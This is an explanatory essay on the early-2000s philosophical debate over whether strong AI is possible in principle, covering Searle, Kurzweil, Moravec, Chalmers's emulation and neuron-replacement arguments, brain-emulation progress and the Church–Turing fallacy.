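# Is strong AI possible in principle? The arguments of the early 2000s

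## What was the debate about, and who took part?

In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle gave the name "strong AI" to the thesis that a suitably programmed computer has a mind, with understanding and beliefs of its own, simply because it runs the program. Other writers have since used the term for a machine that can do whatever a human being can do by thinking, leaving open whether it has a mind. Between about 1999 and 2006, philosophers, computer scientists and critics of materialism argued over whether strong AI in either sense is possible in principle, meaning that logic, mathematics and the laws of nature do not rule it out, however distant or costly it may be.

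The question is older than the computer. Julien La Mettrie and other eighteenth-century French materialists held that a human being is a kind of machine, and in 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing asked whether a machine can think. Turing also answered a list of objections. *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter of the standard AI textbook of the time (Russell and Norvig, 2003), says this list includes virtually every objection that critics raised in the next half-century. In two new popular books in 1999, an inventor and a roboticist announced that machines would soon overtake people.

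### Four claims

The word "possible" ran together at least four claims:

1. Some built system could match human cognition.
2. A digital computer could match human behaviour.
3. A digital computer could be conscious, meaning that there could be something it is like to be that computer.
4. A computer could have a mind merely by running a program. This is strong AI in Searle's sense.

Chess, taken as a stand-in for human cognition as a whole, shows how a person can accept one of these claims and deny the next. Anyone who thinks that a grandmaster's brain is a physical organ will probably grant that engineers could in principle build another physical thing that plays as well, if only by copying the brain. The same person may doubt that a digital computer could do it. They might agree with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus that a grandmaster "just sees the board as demanding a certain move", and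 suppose that no list of instructions will produce that kind of seeing. IBM's Deep Blue settled that doubt for chess in 1997, when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. But a person can grant that a computer plays like a champion and still deny that it feels anything. Someone could also allow that a chess computer might be conscious because its circuits have the right physical powers, yet hold that a clerk who worked through the same program with pencil and paper would produce the moves without creating a new mind. Searle's position was close to this. Russell and Norvig report that he allowed that the brain might be running a program, but held that the same program on the wrong kind of machine would not be a mind.

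The claims grow bolder down the list, but a later claim does not always imply the earlier ones. For example, a computer might be dimly sentient without matching human behaviour in any area.

The philosopher Barry Dainton made similar distinctions for his students in the University of Liverpool's *Brief Introduction to the Philosophy of AI*. He thought it was a dull question whether anyone could build an intelligent machine. If any form of materialism is true, people are already intelligent machines made of molecular machinery, so more such machines must be possible. He found it more interesting to ask whether a computer could be intelligent. He also warned against arguing that AI is impossible because a computer would not be conscious. That argument depends on the premise that intelligence requires consciousness, and he thought nobody had yet made a compelling case for it.

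Authors used the label "strong AI" for different claims. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* defines it as the claim that some artificial computation is thought. Russell and Norvig define it as the claim that machines that act intelligently are actually thinking, and "weak AI" as the claim that machines could act intelligently. The mathematician and philosopher William Dembski, a critic of materialism, used "strong AI" for the view that machine and human intelligence are functionally equivalent. Searle's definition is the narrowest. A reader who applies one author's definition to another's argument will misjudge what the argument has refuted. "Human-level machine intelligence" is a clearer term for ability alone. It means a machine that performs every cognitive task as well as a human, whether or not it is conscious.

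### The basic concepts

The word "machine" also had more than one meaning. In most of the debate, a machine is any built physical system that works by physical law, such as a digital computer. Dembski's definition, in First Things' *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (1999), is wider: "any integrated system of parts whose motions and modifications entirely characterize the system", where all the parts are physical. This definition includes organisms, so asking whether humans are machines means asking whether physicalism is true. Physicalism, which critics usually called "materialism", is the view that everything about the mind is physical or fixed by the physical. Dembski answered no, but his answer alone does not settle how well a computer could behave.

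The theory of computers starts from the Turing machine, a device that Turing described on paper in 1936. A tape divided into squares runs through it, and each square can hold one symbol. The device scans one square at a time. Its internal condition and the scanned symbol together determine whether it writes or erases a symbol, moves the tape by one square, or changes its condition. Turing showed that a single such machine can do the work of any other if it has a description of the other on its tape. Digital computers are physical versions of that universal machine, except that their memory is finite. Dainton therefore remarked that if intelligence can be programmed at all, an ordinary PC could run the program, even if only slowly. For the same reason, people could argue about whether strong AI was possible in principle without waiting for better hardware.

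The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation for which there is an effective method. An effective method is a finite set of exact instructions that a person could follow with paper and pencil and without ingenuity. The thesis does not imply that a computer can reproduce whatever a brain, or any other physical system, does. Philosophers of mind often misunderstood the thesis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997).

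Two theories of mind supported the possibility of strong AI. Functionalism defines a mental state by its causal role between input and output, so neurons and silicon with the same causal organisation would have the same mental states. Computationalism is the view that thinking is a form of computation. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, this is logically independent of the claim that computers can think, though the two are easy to confuse. Some artificial computation could be thought even if human thinking were not computation, and all thought could be computation even if no artificial computation were thought. Searle rejected both theories without appealing to a soul. His view, biological naturalism, is that neurons cause mental states through their particular physical properties, and that people are biological machines that have minds.

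Searle distinguished simulation, which models a process, from duplication, which reproduces its causal powers. A computer simulation of a storm gets nobody wet, and he saw no reason to expect more from a simulation of mental processes. Russell and Norvig replied that most people would call a computer simulation of addition addition, and a simulated game of chess a game of chess. Whether a mind is more like a storm or like addition depends on one's theory of mind, so the examples cannot settle which theory is right. The hardest case for both sides is brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. A functionalist expects such a model to have a mind if it copies the brain's causal organisation, while Searle would consider it only a very good simulation.

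The Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a human, most directly tests behaviour. Turing predicted that by about 2000 a program would fool an average judge 30 per cent of the time after five minutes of questions. He was wrong about the date, since the judges at the 2000 Loebner Prize, an annual competition of this kind, identified the machine every time. Failing the test proves little in principle, because a machine could be as clever as a person and still be bad at passing for one. Dainton doubted that passing would prove intelligence either. He imagined a computer that stores every possible sensible conversation as a book. At each turn it finds the books that begin with the conversation so far, picks one at random and gives the next line. It would pass as often as a person does, arguably without thinking. He admitted that perhaps no real computer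 could store so many books, but in that case the test is good evidence because of this practical limit, and passing is not in itself enough for intelligence.

### From Lake Tahoe to the 2002 book

In the autumn of 1998 the technology writer George Gilder held his Telecosm conference at Lake Tahoe. One session discussed *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a book by Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for his speech-recognition software. Dembski (2021) recalls in *Are We Spiritual Machines? Are We Machines at All?* that he moderated the discussion. Viking published Kurzweil's book at the start of 1999. In it Kurzweil calculated that computers would pass the human brain in computational power in around 2020, a date that Tech Monitor highlighted in its notice of the book. He expected people to scan their brains, load the result into computers and live on as programs, while those who refused would become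 "pets" of the new intelligences. According to Dainton's summary, Kurzweil forecast that once computers had matched the brain, they would routinely pass valid forms of the Turing test and claim to be conscious, and that people would largely accept the claims. His timetable has behaviour and consciousness arriving together, but people's acceptance of the claims would not show that they were true.

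Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* at about the same time, with a similar message. Philosophers replied quickly. John Searle reviewed Kurzweil's book in The New York Review of Books of April 8, 1999, as "I Married a Computer". He accused Kurzweil of "a series of conceptual confusions" and returned to his Chinese room, a 1980 thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules but understands none of it. Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil*, called the argument "hoary" and thought it showed a wide gap between the intuitions of traditional philosophy and the findings of newer sciences of mind. Three weeks after Searle's review, Diane Proudfoot wrote in *Science* that Kurzweil's blunders in history and philosophy inspired "little confidence in his imaginings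 about the future". The Nature Institute's *Where Shall the Mind Look for Itself?* cites both reviews sympathetically but calls it a mistake to dismiss Kurzweil's book too casually.

Dembski's essay followed in October in *First Things*, a religious magazine. A shortened version appeared in *Are We Spiritual Machines? Ray Kurzweil vs. the Critics of Strong A.I.* (2002), a book that grew out of the Telecosm session. Kurzweil opened the book, four critics answered him, and he replied to each.

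The publisher was the Discovery Institute in Seattle, which Gilder had helped found and which promotes intelligent design, the doctrine that living things show the work of an intelligent cause and that undirected natural processes cannot account for them. The debate mattered to the institute because, if matter in the right arrangement is enough for a mind, then intelligence is a late product of unintelligent causes, and the doctrine loses much of its appeal. Dembski complained in the First Things essay that the materialist makes intelligent agency a "derivative mode of causation". Jay Richards, who edited the volume and worked at the institute, put the issue in the same terms in *Kiss me, you human* (2001), a press article on Steven Spielberg's film *A.I.* He saw the debate as one about "fundamental metaphysical theological convictions", above all whether mind is reducible to mechanism or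 to computation.

The choice of critics reflects this background. Dembski was a leading theorist of intelligent design, and Michael Denton, a biologist, had written an attack on Darwinian evolution that inspired much of the movement. The other two critics were Searle, who believed that brains produce minds by ordinary biology, and Thomas Ray, an evolutionary biologist who bred self-copying programs inside computers. The volume therefore included some critics who denied that humans are machines and others who objected only that Kurzweil had misunderstood which machines have minds. It included neither Dreyfus nor anyone whose main argument came from mathematical logic, so it is a poor guide to the full range of objections. The choice of publisher does not weaken the arguments, and Searle's had already appeared elsewhere.

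Kurzweil kept debating his critics after the book came out. He joined Richards and Dembski for an online discussion, ISCID's *Live Moderated Chat*, and Thomas Ray sent written comments from Kyoto. In 2002 Kurzweil also made a public bet that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. On November 30, 2006, he debated the Yale computer scientist David Gelernter at MIT, with the roboticist Rodney Brooks moderating. By then the disagreement had shifted. KurzweilAI's *Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness* (2006) says they debated whether people can build conscious machines or only superintelligent "zombies", systems that behave intelligently but experience nothing. That wording assumes machines can be highly intelligent and leaves their consciousness in dispute.

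Older, slower academic debates ran alongside this. The philosopher J. R. Lucas had argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, shows that minds are not machines, and the mathematician Roger Penrose renewed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. Philosophers had disputed the Chinese room since 1980. A third debate was about what can be computed at all. In April 1999, the month of Searle's review, Proudfoot and Jack Copeland suggested in *Scientific American* that Turing had foreseen machines able to compute more than any Turing machine can, and Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges objected sharply.

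### How AI researchers saw the question

Most people who built AI systems took little part in the debate. Russell and Norvig, in the second edition of their textbook, wrote that most researchers take weak AI for granted and "don't care about the strong AI hypothesis", so long as their programs work. They cited no survey for this, though an audience poll at a Dartmouth conference in 2006 later measured opinion on a related question. They shared the attitude, and thought "Can machines think?" was as ill-defined as asking whether machines can swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but that submarines don't swim, and engineers' work doesn't depend on either answer.

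They were confident about behaviour partly because of what programs already did. One program had graded millions of essays for a business-school admission test since 1999 and agreed with human graders 97 per cent of the time, about as often as two human graders agree. They conceded that computers were still bad at many things, including open-ended conversation.

Russell and Norvig also argued that AI is possible by definition if it is the search for the best program on a given computer. A computer with *k* bits of storage can hold exactly 2<sup>*k*</sup> different programs, so the best one could in principle be found by listing and testing them all, though nobody could do this in practice for any large *k*. This argument shows that every computer has a best program, but it leaves open whether any computer's best program would be as good as a human being. They acknowledged that this comparison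 between two architectures, human and machine, was the one that interested philosophers.

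## Why think that nothing rules out a machine as intelligent as a human?

People who thought such a machine possible in principle mostly relied on three arguments about the brain. The argument from existence is that some physical things already think, so some built system could match human cognition (claim 1). The argument from brain emulation is that a brain could be copied into a computer, so a digital computer could match human behaviour (claim 2). In the argument from gradual replacement, chips replace neurons one at a time, which is meant to show that a digital computer could be conscious (claim 3). Whether any of these arguments supports claim 4, Searle's strong AI, depends on what counts as merely running a program.

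### Brains already think

The argument from existence is short:

1. Human beings think.
2. They think with their brains, and a brain is a physical system that works by physical law.
3. So at least one kind of physical system can think.
4. Whatever physical features enable a brain to think, people could in principle build another system that has them.
5. So people could in principle build a system that thinks.

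This is the reasoning behind Dainton's remark that the possibility of intelligent machines is a dull question. Writers often stop at line 3, but the argument also needs line 4. A thing's existence shows that the laws of nature allow it, but doesn't show that there is a way to make one. For brains the gap is small, because ordinary chemistry builds a new one from food in every pregnancy. Someone who accepts line 2 but rejects line 4 has to hold that growth in a womb can do something with atoms that no other process ever could. It is easy to imagine practical obstacles to doing it another way, but a law of nature that ruled it out would be very odd.

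The argument therefore depends mostly on line 2. Anyone who thinks that an immaterial soul does the thinking will reject that line, and the argument gives them no reason to change their mind. Searle, however, could accept every line, since none of them mentions a program.

The conclusion is also weaker than it looks, because it leaves open what the machine would be made of. A neuron-for-neuron copy of a human brain, grown from living tissue, would satisfy line 5, but nobody would call it a computer.

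### Copying the brain into a computer

Kurzweil (2000) also described how researchers might build a machine as intelligent as a human, starting from a very detailed scan of a brain. They could study the brain's regions and learn from how each one works, or they could copy the whole scan into a "neural computer" of sufficient capacity. Copying it would require them to understand the brain's local processes, but not how the brain as a whole produces thought. If someone scanned Kurzweil's own brain and recreated it in 2035, he expected the result, after some refinement, to act as if it were him, with his skills, memories and personality.

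In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology*, Kurzweil (2002) wrote that the dispute had moved from hardware to software. He argued that the software could come from reverse engineering the brain, which he compared to the Human Genome Project. His best example was the work of Lloyd Watts, who had combined the findings of dozens of neurobiologists in a software model of about fifteen regions of the human auditory system. The model performed very similarly to people on hearing tests and could pick out one voice against background noise. Kurzweil called it a "conservative scenario" that a detailed model of the entire brain would exist within twenty-five years, or by 2027.

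He also argued that the brain cannot be hopelessly complex, because the genome that specifies it comes to only about twelve million bytes once its redundancies are removed. That figure is a poor guide to the difficulty of copying an adult brain, because the genome only guides the brain's growth, while skills and memories come largely from later experience. A scan that stored one byte for each of the brain's hundred trillion or so connections would take up about eight million times as much space as the compressed genome. The genome's size would be more relevant to building a program that starts out like an infant and learns.

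In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gave the emulation argument a stricter form. He used "AI" to mean artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human, and he required an emulation to match the brain's behaviour only approximately.

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
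4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries. A "defeater" is anything that stops intelligent beings from using a capacity they have, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research. A reader who only wants to know whether strong AI is possible in principle can ignore the dates and defeaters and replace "will" with "could".

Chalmers supported premise 1 from biology. Every organ of the body appears to be a complex system of parts that interact according to laws, and he saw no reason to make an exception for the brain. Premise 2 follows if microphysical processes can be simulated as closely as one likes, and if simulating them closely enough is a way to emulate any machine. Whether physics permits this is a separate question. Premise 3 is nearly true by definition, because Chalmers stipulated that intelligence, for this argument, is a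 matter of behaviour and dispositions to behave. Because of this stipulation, the argument supports claim 2 but not claim 3.

Chalmers sorted the well-known objections by the premise they attack. Lucas thought that people are more sophisticated than any machine. Penrose and Dreyfus thought that no computational machine could emulate human cognition. Chalmers replied that the AI need not be an ordinary computer, or a computer at all. Penrose believed that the brain exploits quantum processes that no algorithm captures, but if so, engineers could build a device that exploits them too. Dreyfus also allowed that the brain might be a mechanism, but not one that follows rules for manipulating symbols.

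That reply defends claim 1 by giving up claim 2. Chalmers could accept this because his subject was what would happen once machines became more intelligent than people, and any artificial system would do for that purpose. Anyone asking whether a digital computer could match a human being still needs to answer the objections of Penrose and Dreyfus.

Chalmers thought the most important remaining objection was a strong dualism like Descartes's, which holds that something nonphysical affects the brain and cannot be emulated or created artificially. He saw little evidence for it, but he did not consider the matter entirely settled while people know so little about the brain and consciousness.

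### How much computing would it take?

Much of the public argument around 1999 was about speed. Kurzweil counted connections. He put their number at about 100 trillion and allowed each one 200 calculations a second, with all of them working at once:

10<sup>14</sup> connections × 200 calculations a second = 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second

In Edge's *The Singularity*, he put the same total at 20 million billion and expected a thousand dollars to buy that much computing in about twenty years.

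Moravec started from the retina, because robot-vision programs already did a comparable job. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, reckoned that a program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or one movement in a video image. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

100 × 10<sup>6</sup> × 10 = 10<sup>9</sup> instructions a second for the retina

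10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>5</sup> = 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second for the brain

Kurzweil and Moravec were measuring different things. Kurzweil's method counts every connection at the same rate, whatever it contributes. Moravec asked how much computation a program would need to produce the same output, so he left out anything in the tissue that does not affect the output. His method also assumes that programs can replace the rest of the brain as efficiently as the retina, which is one of the few parts that anyone understands well. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, called the step from retina to brain a "risky extrapolation". He had reason to, since an earlier estimate of his, which he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, used the same figure for the retina but scaled it up by the number of neurons, and the result was 10<sup>13</sup>, a tenth of his later figure.

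Kurzweil's figure is 200 times Moravec's, a difference of fewer than eight doublings. According to Moravec, the computing power that a given sum buys doubled every eighteen months in the 1980s and about once a year in the 1990s. The difference would therefore delay sufficient hardware by under eight years at the faster rate and by eleven or twelve at the slower one. If both figures were far too low and an emulation needed a million times as much computing power as Kurzweil thought, that would add twenty more doublings, which would take twenty to thirty years at those rates and far longer if chips stopped improving.

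None of this affects what is possible in principle, since a slower computer would only take longer, as Dainton remarked of the ordinary PC. An estimate would matter here only if it showed that no finite number of calculations was enough, or that the number needed was too large for any computer that could physically exist. Neither man's figure gives any reason to think either is true.

Fast hardware alone would not make a machine intelligent. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s. But in *Rise of the Robots* he predicted that robots with brains of that speed would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, so he allowed considerable time for the rest of the work. Chalmers thought that software had always been the bigger bottleneck and that hardware trends were a poor guide to when AI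 would arrive.

### Where brain emulation stands

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. It measures progress since 2008, when Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a technical roadmap for the field.

They follow that roadmap in defining emulation more strictly than Chalmers did. In their usage, a simulation matches a system's outputs but need not reproduce the causes inside it, while an emulation matches the outputs because it reproduces the internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of detail. They give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary, which might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably make something up, while an emulation of the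 writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. In Searle's terms, both would still be simulations.

The work consists of recording a living brain's activity, mapping its wiring, and running a model that controls a body. Zanichelli and colleagues found that progress varies widely from animal to animal. Calcium imaging, which appears in the table, tracks neurons' activity with fluorescent indicators.

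| Animal | Wiring map | Recordings and models |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | Complete | Embodied models reproduce specific behaviours |
| Fruit fly | Several complete maps of adult brains | Whole-brain models reproduce known circuit dynamics |
| Zebrafish larva | Scans of several whole brains, with proofreading under way | Calcium imaging covers nearly the whole brain |
| Mouse | No complete map | Calcium imaging reaches about a million neurons of the cortex |
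| Human | No complete map | Simulations approach full scale, but with simplified neurons |

The cost of mapping neurons has fallen steeply, from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the original roundworm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Mapping a mammal's brain is still expensive. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for the 70 million neurons of a mouse. Imaging them would take twenty electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. Paying people to correct the computer's tracing of the neurons would cost another $7–21 billion.

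The wiring alone is not enough. Zanichelli and colleagues say that inferring what a neuron does from its structure is an unsolved problem. Most maps lack the molecular information that would help, such as which receptors sit at which synapse. Researchers rarely have a wiring map and recordings of activity from the same animal, and no method has yet recorded every spike from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. In his second scenario, Kurzweil expected to copy a brain by understanding only its local processes, but knowledge of those processes is a large part of what is missing.

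Computing speed, by contrast, has turned out to matter less than the 1999 debate suggested. The main hardware limits on simulations at the scale of a mammal's brain are now memory and the connections between processors. The online overview of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* identifies experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the field's overall bottleneck.

The same overview considers faithful emulations of brains with under a million neurons, such as those of flies and bees, increasingly plausible, perhaps within the decade and at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, scientists now regard a human emulation as a matter of "when, not if", though probably a few decades away. The institute is not neutral,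 because one of its scientists helped to write the report. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes to Sandberg and Bostrom a probability of about 50 per cent for human emulation by 2064, and adds that the date depends heavily on which features of neurons are essential. On any of these views, Kurzweil's forecast of a detailed model by 2027 was much too early.

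Premise 2 of Chalmers's argument is an extrapolation until someone builds a brain emulation. Nobody knows which biological details an emulation needs. Besides neurons and synapses, it may need glial cells, hormones, gap junctions and individual proteins. Zanichelli and colleagues regard which of these it needs as a strictly empirical question. If all of them matter, building an emulation will take much more work, but of the same kind.

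The slow progress is weak evidence of impossibility, because researchers are short of data. The evidence would be stronger if a team recorded everything that plausibly matters in a fly and built a model from it, but the model persistently failed to behave like the fly for no reason anyone could trace. Nobody has been in a position to try this. The 2025 report leaves out consciousness, and even a human emulation that talked exactly like the original person would establish claim 2 without settling claim 3.

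### What evolution did once

Chalmers had another argument for human-level AI, which does not involve copying anything:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution did so, people can do so too.
3. So, absent defeaters, people will produce human-level AI.

Evolution started without intelligence or foresight. Because people have both, Chalmers inferred that they should in principle be able to produce intelligence much faster. He included the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" in the premises to show exactly where opponents must disagree. The intelligent design supporters associated with the 2002 book would deny premise 1.

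Even a convinced Darwinian can doubt Premise 2. Evolution may have needed an extraordinarily complicated history, or enormous luck, to produce human intelligence. Our existence does little to remove this doubt, since anyone who raises the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was. But the need for luck would make it hard to evolve intelligence again from nothing, and engineers are in a better position because they can study working brains.

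Moravec made a looser version of the argument by comparing the largest nervous systems since the Cambrian period with the memory of large computers since the Second World War. Wormlike animals with a few hundred neurons appeared over 570 million years ago, and machines with a few hundred bits of relay storage appeared around 1940. Early fish had perhaps 100,000 neurons about 470 million years ago, and computers had 100,000 bits by 1955. Extending the comparison, he found that computers gained about as much in a decade as nervous systems had gained in a hundred million years, which is ten million times as fast.

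Moravec conceded that matching one bit to one neuron is arbitrary. The larger problem is that the comparison measures only size, and a computer with as many bits as a fish has neurons may do nothing that a fish does. He also thought that the first broadly competent "universal robots", with minds like a lizard's, might appear by 2010, but they did not. His point about method has held up better. Natural intelligence evolved in small steps, each of which produced a working animal, so engineers might also build intelligence in small steps without first finding a grand theory of the mind.

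The evolutionary argument supports claim 1. It extends to claim 2 if the artificial evolution happens inside a computer, which was one of the routes Chalmers had in mind. He also listed brain emulation, machine learning and writing a program directly, and doubted only the last. He acknowledged that every route had so far proved surprisingly difficult, and that the long series of failed predictions should make people more cautious.

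### Replacing neurons one at a time

The arguments so far don't support claim 3, because a machine might do everything a person does and feel nothing. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) tried to close this gap with a thought experiment that other philosophers had already discussed in various forms. He used it to defend his principle of organisational invariance, that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same kind of conscious experience. Functional organisation is the pattern in which the parts of a system affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the throb of a headache.

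The argument assumes the opposite of what he wants to show and looks for trouble:

1. Suppose that a silicon system could have the same functional organisation as a conscious person and yet have no experience. Call it Robot.
2. Then there is a series of systems that runs from the person to Robot. In the first, a chip replaces one neuron and does exactly the same local job. In the next, chips replace two neighbouring neurons, and so on until no neurons are left. The functional organisation stays the same throughout, and so does the behaviour.
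3. The person at the start has rich experience and Robot has none. So somewhere along the series experience either vanishes suddenly or fades away.
4. It is very implausible that it vanishes suddenly.
5. It is very implausible that it fades away.
6. So the supposition in line 1 is probably false, and Robot is conscious.

Chalmers argued against sudden disappearance on the grounds that a single neuron would then make the difference between a full field of experience and none. A surgeon could turn someone's experience on and off by swapping that neuron for its chip and back again. No known fundamental law of nature contains such a jump, and it would be arbitrary to place the jump at any particular point, such as 50 or 75 per cent silicon.

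Chalmers argued against fading by describing Joe, who is halfway along the series. At a basketball game, Joe exclaims over the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains about the noise and his throbbing head. If experience fades, Joe sees something like pale pink, hears a distant rumble and feels only a mild twinge. He is conscious and rational, and his thinking works normally, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing and cannot find out. Chalmers thought it much more plausible that Joe's experience is as vivid as he says.

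Ordinary cases of fading differ from Joe's. People who are falling asleep do not insist that they are wide awake, because their functioning declines along with their experience. Some patients deny that they are blind, but their capacity to form beliefs is damaged, while Joe's is intact by hypothesis. Chalmers accepted that there could be a continuum of cases and gave a separate reason for doubting the ones in the middle, so his argument differs from the old one that removes one grain at a time to prove that a single grain is a heap.

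In a 1992 book, Searle had already proposed another way to imagine the middle cases. As silicon replaces more of the brain, the patient's experience shrinks and he knows it. When the doctors hold up a red object, he wants to cry out that he is going blind, but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. On this account, the patient is not mistaken about his own experience, but he has lost control of his body. Chalmers answered that no part of the system could be the basis for the patient's horror. The remaining neurons work just as they did when they supported thoughts about basketball, and Searle would hardly attribute the new beliefs to the chips. The despairing thoughts would therefore have to be independent of everything that happens in the brain. That result is especially uncomfortable for Searle, because he held that neurons cause mental states.

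Line 5 is the weaker point in the argument. Chalmers relied on the observation that rational, attentive people are generally right about what they are experiencing. That observation comes entirely from people with ordinary brains, and whether it also holds for brains that are half silicon is close to the question at issue. An experiment would not help, because Joe would give the same answers whether or not his experience had faded. Chalmers presented the argument as a plausibility argument, not a proof.

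The fading qualia argument, if it works, shows only that Robot has some experience. Robot might still see blue where the person sees red. To address this, Chalmers imagined giving the person a silicon duplicate of one brain circuit and a switch to move between the two. If the silicon circuit produced a different colour experience, the person would see an apple change from red to blue and back as the switch was flipped, yet notice nothing even while paying full attention. Chalmers found this even less credible than the case of Joe.

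Chalmers is a property dualist, who holds that facts about consciousness involve something in nature over and above the physical facts. He separated two questions that readers often merge: whether experience is anything more than the physical process it accompanies, and which physical systems it accompanies. A dualist can hold that the laws of nature connect experience only to neurons or, as Chalmers does, that they connect it to any system with the right organisation. In 2010 he noted that people were sometimes puzzled to find a dualist sympathetic to machine consciousness, and replied that nothing in property dualism favours creatures with human biology.

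Refuting physicalism would not by itself show that machines cannot be conscious, and establishing it would not show that they can be, as Searle's biological naturalism illustrates. The form of dualism that does threaten the possibility of a machine as intelligent as a human is the stronger one, on which a nonphysical mind intervenes in the brain. It would count against emulation as much as against replacement.

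In the 2002 volume Searle answered the replacement argument differently, saying that anyone who relies on it has abandoned the claim that computation is what matters. He had a point about the early stages of replacement. The first chip has to receive and send chemical signals, which a program alone does not do. The chip is a good replacement because of its effects on the cells around it, and such effects are what Searle meant by causal powers.

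The later stages are harder for Searle. Once two neighbouring neurons have both been replaced, Chalmers removes the chemistry between their replacements and connects them digitally. By the end, chemistry is involved only where the system meets the body. If Searle grants that the chips have the right causal powers, he has accepted a conscious machine made of digital parts. If he denies it, he has to explain what happened to the experience along the way, which returns him to the patient who cannot cry out. His answer therefore doesn't support the view that only neurons have the right causal powers.

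Chalmers's argument is limited because his principle applies only to a physical system whose parts affect one another as the parts of a brain do, and a program considered apart from any machine has no such parts. He still allowed that one person updating written records of every neuron might sustain a conscious system, provided the marks on paper preserved the brain's causal organisation. The dispute over the Chinese room is about whether an ordinary computer running an emulation has that organisation or merely represents it.

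The principle also leaves open whether anything except a brain can have a brain's organisation. In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen points out that the principle could be true even if every conscious system had neurons and glia, because the laws of nature might prevent other materials from having the organisation that consciousness requires. Chalmers saw little evidence that neurons do anything that cannot be computed, but he accepted that if silicon could not do a neuron's job, there would be no Robot for the principle to apply to.

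## Can a digital computer do whatever a brain does?

The emulation argument supports claim 2 only if a digital computer can reproduce what a brain does. The Church–Turing thesis, which logicians developed in the 1930s, does not settle this, though many writers have believed it does. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil described the thesis as covering all problems that a human being can solve. Searle pointed out that it covers only problems that have an algorithm, meaning a step-by-step method of solution. Whether people think by following algorithms is part of what the two sides dispute.

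Searle had been less careful in 1992, when he wrote that, given the thesis, it "follows trivially" that a digital computer can simulate the operations of the brain. This follows only if those operations can be described precisely enough as a series of steps, and the thesis does not guarantee that they can.

### What the thesis is about

The philosopher Jack Copeland, who had argued in *Scientific American* that Turing foresaw more powerful machines, found the same mistake throughout the philosophy of mind. In *Narrow versus Wide Mechanism* (2000), he distinguished two forms of the view that the mind is a machine. The narrow form holds that a Turing machine could imitate the mind, while the wide form allows that the mind may be a machine that no Turing machine can imitate. Someone can accept the Church–Turing thesis, believe that the mind is a machine, and still be undecided between the two.

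The Church-Turing thesis is only about what a human clerk could calculate by rote. Copeland points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that it implies nothing about the limits of machines, since a machine's basic operations may include some that no unaided person can perform. The usual evidence for the thesis is that logicians in the 1930s and later analysed step-by-step calculation in very different ways, and every analysis picked out the same set of functions. That is good evidence about what clerks can calculate, but not about the limits of machines, because none of the logicians was trying to analyse what physical objects can do.

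The faulty argument runs as follows:

1. The brain is a physical mechanism.
2. A Turing machine can calculate whatever a clerk can calculate by rote.
3. So a Turing machine can reproduce whatever the brain does.

The argument needs another premise, that a clerk with enough time and paper could work out by rote whatever the brain does. Copeland's example of the error came from *Could a machine think?* (1990), by the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland. They wrote that the results of Church and Turing entail that a standard digital computer, given the right program and enough memory and time, can compute any rule-governed function from inputs to outputs. Nobody knew which function produces a person's side of a conversation, but they thought a machine could compute it. They inferred that a suitable machine should be able to pass the Turing test.

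The Churchlands hedged by calling the unknown function "presumably effective", but they gave no argument that it is effective, which is the missing premise. They thought classical AI had poor prospects because the brain works very differently, and they put their hopes in massively parallel machines built more like brains.

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini made the objection more exact in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* (2007). He observed that there are only countably many computable functions but uncountably many functions from strings of symbols to strings of symbols. All the programs could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but no such numbering could include all the functions. Nearly all of these functions are therefore uncomputable, including some that follow a definite rule. In *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, on The Brains Blog,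 Piccinini reports his astonishment at finding the fallacy in a 2006 encyclopedia entry on AI published under his own name.

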